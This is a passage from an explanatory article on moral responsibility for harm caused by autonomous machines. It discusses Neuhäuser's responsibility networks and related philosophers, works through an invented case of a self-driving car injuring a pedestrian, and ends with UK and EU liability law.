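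Loh denies that a self-driving car can be a subject in the network, but allows that it can be an object or even an addressee. The car can be an object because the manufacturer is responsible for how it behaves. It is harder to see the car as an addressee, even though an addressee needs none of the abilities that a subject needs, and for Loh even a legal norm can be one. The owner has the brakes checked for the sake of the people in the street, and it would be strange to say that she owes this to the car.

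Loh gives two reasons for denying that the car can be a subject. The first is that it cannot learn, so its abilities are only about as developed as those of an infant or an animal. This reason is weaker now that developers train driving software on large amounts of recorded driving, although the software does not usually keep learning on the road. The second is that better qualified human subjects are always available. This does not fit well with Loh's own rule that responsibility follows ability, which implies that a car with a little ability should have a little responsibility, however capable the people around it are. Loh does allow that very advanced machines might one day partly excuse their makers, much as nearly grown children partly excuse their parents.

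Loh later came to think that networks do not change the traditional idea of responsibility enough. Coeckelbergh and Loh (2020), in *Transformations of Responsibility in the Age of Automation*, argue that the traditional idea picks out responsible parties by their abilities. Accounts of network or hybrid responsibility that keep this idea still cannot assign responsibility when nobody has the right abilities. They propose starting with the one who needs an answer. Following the philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, they suggest that another's appeal makes me responsible before anyone has examined my abilities. Following Bruno Latour, they add that the other could be an animal or a thing, with humans speaking for it.

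This describes well how a passer-by should react to someone lying injured in the road, but it is less helpful for deciding which of five organisations should change its procedures. Coeckelbergh and Loh admit that their approach does not easily extend to collective and global problems, which are the problems Loh wanted networks for.

### An illustration: a self-driving car injures a pedestrian

The following case is invented, and neither Neuhäuser nor Loh discusses it. A car-sharing firm rents out self-driving cars with a person in the driver's seat who can take over. One evening a woman crosses the road carrying a large sheet of cardboard. The software mistakes the cardboard for a road sign, and the car brakes too late and hits her, breaking her leg. Nobody had foreseen this particular mistake.

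| Party | Before the accident | After the accident |
|---|---|---|
| Designer (the team that develops the driving software) | Test the software on pedestrians who are partly hidden or carrying things, and report its weaknesses to the producer | Explain why the software misread the cardboard, and correct it |
| Producer (the car company) | Decide whether the car is safe enough to sell, and describe its limits honestly | Answer for the decision to sell it, update every car of this type, and compensate the woman if the car was defective |
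| Operator (the car-sharing firm) | Maintain the cameras and brakes, install updates, and tell customers when they must pay attention | Hand over the car's records, answer for any missed maintenance, and withdraw similar cars until they are safe |
| User (the person in the driver's seat) | Watch the road as instructed, and be ready to brake | Help the woman, say truthfully what happened, and answer for any inattention |
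| Regulator | Set the tests that a car must pass, and require firms to report accidents | Investigate, answer for any gap in the tests, and change them for all producers |

The tasks before the accident are forward-looking. Some of the tasks after it are backward-looking, such as defending the producer's decision to sell the car, and others are forward-looking, such as updating the other cars. The producer has to update them even if its decision to sell was reasonable. The car is the object of most of these responsibilities, but it bears none of them itself.

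Who is responsible for what depends on the details. If the designers had already corrected the mistake but the car-sharing firm had not installed the update, most of the blame would shift to the firm. If the producer had advertised that customers could safely watch films on the way, it would be unfair to blame the user for doing so.

Loh suggests that German civil law already contains the beginnings of a responsibility network, because courts can divide damages according to fault. Someone injured by a self-driving car can first claim against its keeper, in this case the car-sharing firm. The keeper may be able to recover the money from the manufacturer, which may then claim against the software maker. The injured person therefore does not have to find the faulty line of code before claiming compensation.

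Loh and Loh would treat the user and the car as one hybrid system within the network. They think this system can take on a shared responsibility that differs from that of the engineers and the other parties. They consider dilemmas in which a car can avoid hitting some people only by hitting others. They conclude that as long as the car has something like a driver, she must be responsible for moral decisions that the traffic rules leave open.

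The word "shared" is misleading if the car cannot bear any responsibility, as Loh later argued, because the driver is then the only one of the two who can be blamed. The conclusion is also hard on a driver who has a second to react after an hour with nothing to do. A driverless taxi has no driver to make such decisions, and the passenger sits in the back and cannot brake, so the designers, the taxi company and the regulator have to make them in advance.

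## Does the network close the responsibility gap?

Neuhäuser accepts the third step of Matthias's argument, that the machine is not a moral agent. He also seems to accept the first, since he mentions the control and knowledge conditions in a note without disputing them. To answer Matthias, he therefore has to challenge either the second step, that no human sufficiently controls or foresees what the machine does, or the inference from that step to the conclusion that no one is responsible. What follows is a reconstruction of how he could do so.

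The idea of a network lets Neuhäuser agree with Matthias in part. In the example of the car that mistakes a sheet of cardboard for a road sign, Matthias is right that nobody controlled or foresaw the late braking. But the designers chose which tests to run, the producer decided to sell the car, and the car-sharing firm decided when to install updates. Each can be responsible for its own decision, and for the injury to the extent that the decision led to it. Matthias also considers only human beings and the machine. Neuhäuser adds companies, although a company too must have had enough knowledge and control to be responsible.

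Whether the network closes the gap depends on how large the gap was. The overview article *Responsibility gaps* defines a gap as a mismatch between the responsibility that leading theories allow us to attribute to people and the amount that, intuitively, someone should bear. On this definition, a network can narrow a gap without closing it.

### Blame for neglected duties

Many duties in a network concern the future, and a critic may object that such duties don't settle who is to blame for past harm. If a robot dog breaks a child's arm, her parents want to know who wronged her, and learning who must reprogram the dog does not tell them.

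However, we can blame people for neglecting duties of this kind. Suppose the manufacturer has heard of three dogs galloping indoors and done nothing by the time a fourth runs into a child. The firm could not have known that this dog would gallop in this flat, but it knew enough to limit all the dogs' speed. We can blame it for the injury as well as the delay, because the reason to limit the speed was to prevent such injuries. If the dog's battery had caught fire instead, the firm's failure to limit the dog's speed would have been irrelevant.

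This reply does not cover the first child. If the firm tested the dog thoroughly and nobody had yet reported a gallop, it may be that nobody neglected a duty and nobody is to blame. Neuhäuser could answer that this is the right result. When a careful driver hits a child who runs out from behind a van, we do not insist that someone must be to blame, and Matthias himself takes this view of the remote-controlled Mars vehicle.

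Responsibility is harder to assign when everybody is slightly at fault. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List discusses the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the ferry company, but nobody was held legally responsible to a degree that seemed to match the disaster. List thinks the law should have treated the company itself as responsible, and Neuhäuser's theory of companies implies the same. But if the small failures had occurred in five separate organisations, no single company could bear the remaining responsibility, and neither could the network, because it is not an agent. In such cases, some of the responsibility gap remains.

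### Too much responsibility

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), argues that harm from AI usually leaves us with too many responsible people rather than too few. He uses "responsibility" to mean having to answer for what one did. His model is the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver still caused the accident, and everyone who drives has an obligation to guard against such accidents. Kiener thinks those two facts are enough to make the driver answerable. He owes the parents an account of what happened, and he would disrespect them by dismissing it as bad luck that had nothing to do with him.

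Kiener supports this with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner, who held that a reason does not disappear when we fail to act on it. A father who does not take his children to the beach today ought to take them tomorrow, or at least apologise. Likewise, a driver who could not prevent the accident ought to do the next best thing, which includes answering for it. Kiener admits that this argument is not conclusive. The philosopher David Shoemaker denies that the driver is answerable, because the accident does not reflect his judgement.

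A crash involving AI can put many people in the lorry driver's position. In one of Kiener's examples, Carol designs software that speeds a car up when the road looks clear, but it sometimes mistakes a brief gap in the fog for a clear road. Dan, the car's owner, has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip poorly in the wet. The car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone. Kiener thinks that Carol and Dan must both answer for the whole crash, because adding more people does not reduce each person's responsibility. The testers, the regulators and the designers of the car's displays may have to answer too. Questioning all of them is impractical, but picking out a few seems arbitrary and unfair.

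The network helps with this problem. If companies can answer for what they do, Carol's employer can answer for its engineers, and the victim has to deal with only a few organisations. The organisations' roles also give the victim a reason to start with one of them, such as the company that decided the car was safe to sell. Kiener himself accepts that it may be appropriate to approach those with more responsibility first.

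Kiener's account also helps Neuhäuser with the case of the first child hurt by the robot dog. Even if nobody neglected a duty, the manufacturer still owes her parents an explanation. Kiener suggests that an explanation may be enough, and that blame should follow only if it reveals a fault. This seems right for an isolated accident, but it is less satisfying when five organisations were each a little careless, because the victim could receive five honest explanations without anyone accepting that the injury was largely their doing.

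### What people know together

In *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, Hakli and Mäkelä argue that no collection of human beings has the knowledge and control that each individual lacks. If the designers, the testers and the car-sharing firm had met beforehand, they still might not have realised that the software would mistake cardboard for a road sign.

But some failures happen because people who each know part of the risk don't share what they know. Carol's team may know that the car speeds up in patchy fog, and Dan's garage may know that his new tyres are bad in the wet. Together they know enough to warn him. The car company could have a duty to specify which tyres are safe, and the garage a duty to check the specification before fitting them. If either neglects its duty, it cannot use its incomplete information as an excuse.

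Where pooling information would not help, people still control how they use the machine. A company that knows its car makes mistakes nobody can predict can limit the car's speed, keep it away from busy pavements or decide not to sell it. These steps require only general knowledge of the risk. Hakli and Mäkelä's objection is not decisive, because Neuhäuser only has to show that the network's members knew enough to carry out their tasks, not that the network as a whole foresaw the accident. Whether the members also deserve blame depends on how large the risk was and what they did about it.

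Hakli and Mäkelä, in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016), go further and question whether groups can be responsible at all. People create a collective agent for their own purposes and design its decision procedure, and the agent can act only through their intentional actions. Hakli and Mäkelä conclude that it is unfair to hold the collective responsible in its own right, and that its members bear the ultimate responsibility.

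If they are right, Neuhäuser has to stop counting companies among the network's responsible members. But their argument fits a small firm run by its founders better than an old bank, whose staff joined long after others had settled its purposes and procedures. The argument also brings back the problem of the board member who wants to repair the damage but cannot release the money, because she controls only her own vote.

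### Machines inside responsible groups

Hakli and Mäkelä also object to hybrid groups in their 2019 paper. They argue, against the view they ascribe to Neuhäuser, that robots cannot be partly responsible if they cannot be moral agents. Neuhäuser can agree, since in the abstract of his 2015 chapter he proposes only to integrate robots into responsible groups and gives them no share of the responsibility.

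Their claim is plausible in any case. When we call someone partly responsible, we usually mean a normal adult who made only part of the contribution, such as one of two drivers in a collision. We may also mean someone whose abilities are still developing, such as a fourteen-year-old. A robot that packs tablets in a hospital is like neither. Some philosophers reply that machines can be partly responsible because they influence what people do, but speed bumps do that too. We also can't make a machine responsible just because nobody else can be held responsible. As List points out, a hurricane does not become responsible for the damage it causes merely because people bear little responsibility for it.

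A group can be responsible even when some of its members are not. In *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, Storrs-Fox argues that this depends on what the human members do. He starts with the scandal in which Britain's National Health Service gave thousands of patients contaminated blood products. Many individuals made mistakes, but he thinks only the British state was fully culpable for the catastrophe. A state can understand moral matters because its members can. If AI agents replace some of the members, the remaining people can still provide that understanding, but the group is culpable for a particular action only if it could apply its moral understanding to that action.

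The hospital probably meets this condition, because its pharmacist can stop the robot and recheck the packets. Suppose the hospital then lets one program order the drugs, another set the doses and a third check them, while people work only in the accounts department. The hospital might no longer be culpable for a wrong dose, though its managers could be culpable for setting up such a system. So if Storrs-Fox is right, adding machines to a responsible group can make it less responsible, and Neuhäuser needs to say which positions people must keep.

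Storrs-Fox argues that the human members alone may not form a group that can be blamed. A company's left-handed employees do not act together as a group, and the people remaining in a largely automated company might be no better coordinated.

### Why companies and not robots?

If a company can be a moral actor without being a person, perhaps a robot can too. List develops this parallel in detail. He defines an agent as something that represents how things are, has goals, and acts on both. Companies and advanced AI systems both do this. He suggests regarding companies as AI systems that run on people instead of electronics.

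To be responsible, an agent also needs the ability to make moral judgements and respond to them, access to the relevant information, and control over its choices. A company can get the first of these from its procedures, for example by setting up an ethics committee whose decisions bind its managers. List sees no reason in principle why engineers could not build the same ability into a machine, although he does not claim that anyone has.

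Neuhäuser can reply that a company's structure is not enough because, on his account, employees take up the moral standpoint on the company's behalf, and a robot has no employees. Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, gives another reason for treating companies and machines differently. He compares designing something to secretly manipulating someone. If a manipulator gives a man the desire to harm his neighbour, the man does what he wants when he harms her, but we excuse him because the desire is not his own. Designers likewise determine what a machine aims at and how it chooses.

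Founders design a company too, but they do not design the people who work there. Its directors can adopt a new environmental policy because they have come to care about rivers. Courtenage thinks this makes the company free enough to be responsible. Developers can also change a machine's aims, but they are not part of the machine, so their freedom does not make it free.

Hakli and Mäkelä use a similar argument against robot responsibility, borrowed from the philosopher Alfred Mele. Mele imagines two people with identical values and abilities. One developed her values herself and the other got hers from manipulators, and Mele holds that only the first is autonomous. Hakli and Mäkelä suggest that a robot resembles the second person, so even a robot with every ability a moral agent needs might not be responsible.

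The comparison with manipulation is weaker than it looks, because manipulators normally override values their victim already had, and a new robot has none. We also hold adults responsible even though their upbringing shaped their values. Courtenage concedes that a very general design might leave a machine enough freedom to be responsible. His example is a robot whose only instructions are to make people happy by being happy itself, and to learn how from happy people.

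Neuhäuser's reply works only as long as robots need people to do their moral thinking for them. List argues that it does not matter how an agent comes to respond to moral reasons, as long as it does. If a machine could weigh objections to its conduct and change it for good reasons, its lack of employees would no longer count against it. Hakli and Mäkelä mention Neuhäuser among the philosophers who doubt that robots have the necessary abilities, and note that engineers can always promise to supply a missing ability in the next generation of robots. Neuhäuser can accept this, because he claims only that current robots are not moral agents.

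The network would still be needed even if robots could be responsible. List thinks people can be responsible for what an AI system does if they operate it, authorise its use or design it. He would permit autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the system or a legal representative is fit to be held responsible. Where it is unrealistic to build a responsible machine, he suggests making its owners or operators pay for any harm, whether or not they were at fault. As long as no machine is fit to be held responsible, his proposals lead to much the same arrangement as Neuhäuser's, in which people and companies answer for what the machine does.

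### Leaving it to someone else

A practical danger of dividing responsibility is that everyone may expect somebody else to act. Kropp and Renner (2026) discuss this danger in child psychotherapy in *Automation, Co-Agency, and Distributed Responsibility*. Their example is Noah, a boy whose case they constructed from observations in two research projects. He began washing his hands compulsively during the pandemic and is now offered a wristband that measures his heart rate variability and skin conductance. When his stress rises, it gently signals him to use the techniques he has learned in therapy.

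The therapists know Noah but understand little about how the device processes its data, and the wristband cannot detect its own malfunctions. It could also do harm while working as intended, for example if Noah starts to avoid every situation that sets it off, which would reinforce his anxiety. Kropp and Renner warn that therapists, technicians and families may each assume that others, or the institution, will take responsibility. Their single constructed case shows how this could happen without anyone being lazy or dishonest, though not how often it does.

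Kropp and Renner, who do not cite Neuhäuser, conclude that we cannot attribute responsibility to separate people or devices, because it arises from the relations between them. This seems to make the danger worse, because it is hard to criticise anyone for failing to check the wristband if checking it is nobody's job in particular. A network in Neuhäuser's sense would instead divide the work. The manufacturer could be responsible for the calibration, the therapist for comparing the signals with what Noah says about his day, and his parents for reporting that he has stopped seeing his friends. Someone at the clinic would also have to make sure the others do their part.

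Their guidelines for such networks would also be more useful if each were assigned to specific people. They recommend, for example, that people continuously check the data processing and keep the design open to revision, but they do not try to settle who should do this. They do point out that people, not AI itself, decide to introduce AI, and those people are a good place to start.

### How the law divides duties

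Legislators have also divided duties among the people and companies involved with a machine. The two laws below address some of the same problems as Neuhäuser's work, though they did not result from it.

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, each self-driving vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", typically its manufacturer or software developer, which has to ensure that the vehicle keeps driving safely and legally. While the car drives itself, the person in the driver's seat cannot be guilty of an offence arising from the way it drives, such as speeding. She must still take over when the car gives a valid signal to do so, and she keeps other duties, such as having insurance. If nobody on board has to be ready to drive, a licensed operator oversees the journey. The Act gives the person in the driver's seat less responsibility than Loh and Loh's proposal, which makes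 her responsible for moral decisions that the traffic rules leave open.

The Act also lets special inspectors investigate accidents to reduce future risks. They do not establish blame or liability, which the police and the courts can still pursue. Under an earlier law from 2018, the car's insurer compensates the victim first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. In June 2025 the government announced pilots of driverless taxi and bus services from spring 2026. It planned to implement the full Act in the second half of 2027.

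The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, concerns compensation. It counts software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for harm caused by defective products even if they were not at fault. Courts must take into account a product's ability to keep learning after it reaches the market. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable if that behaviour causes harm. Matthias thought this same ability excused the manufacturer.

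When several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any one of them and leave them to divide the cost. This deals with Kiener's problem of whom to approach, at least for financial compensation. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it covers only products placed on the market after that date. A manufacturer can still escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defence.
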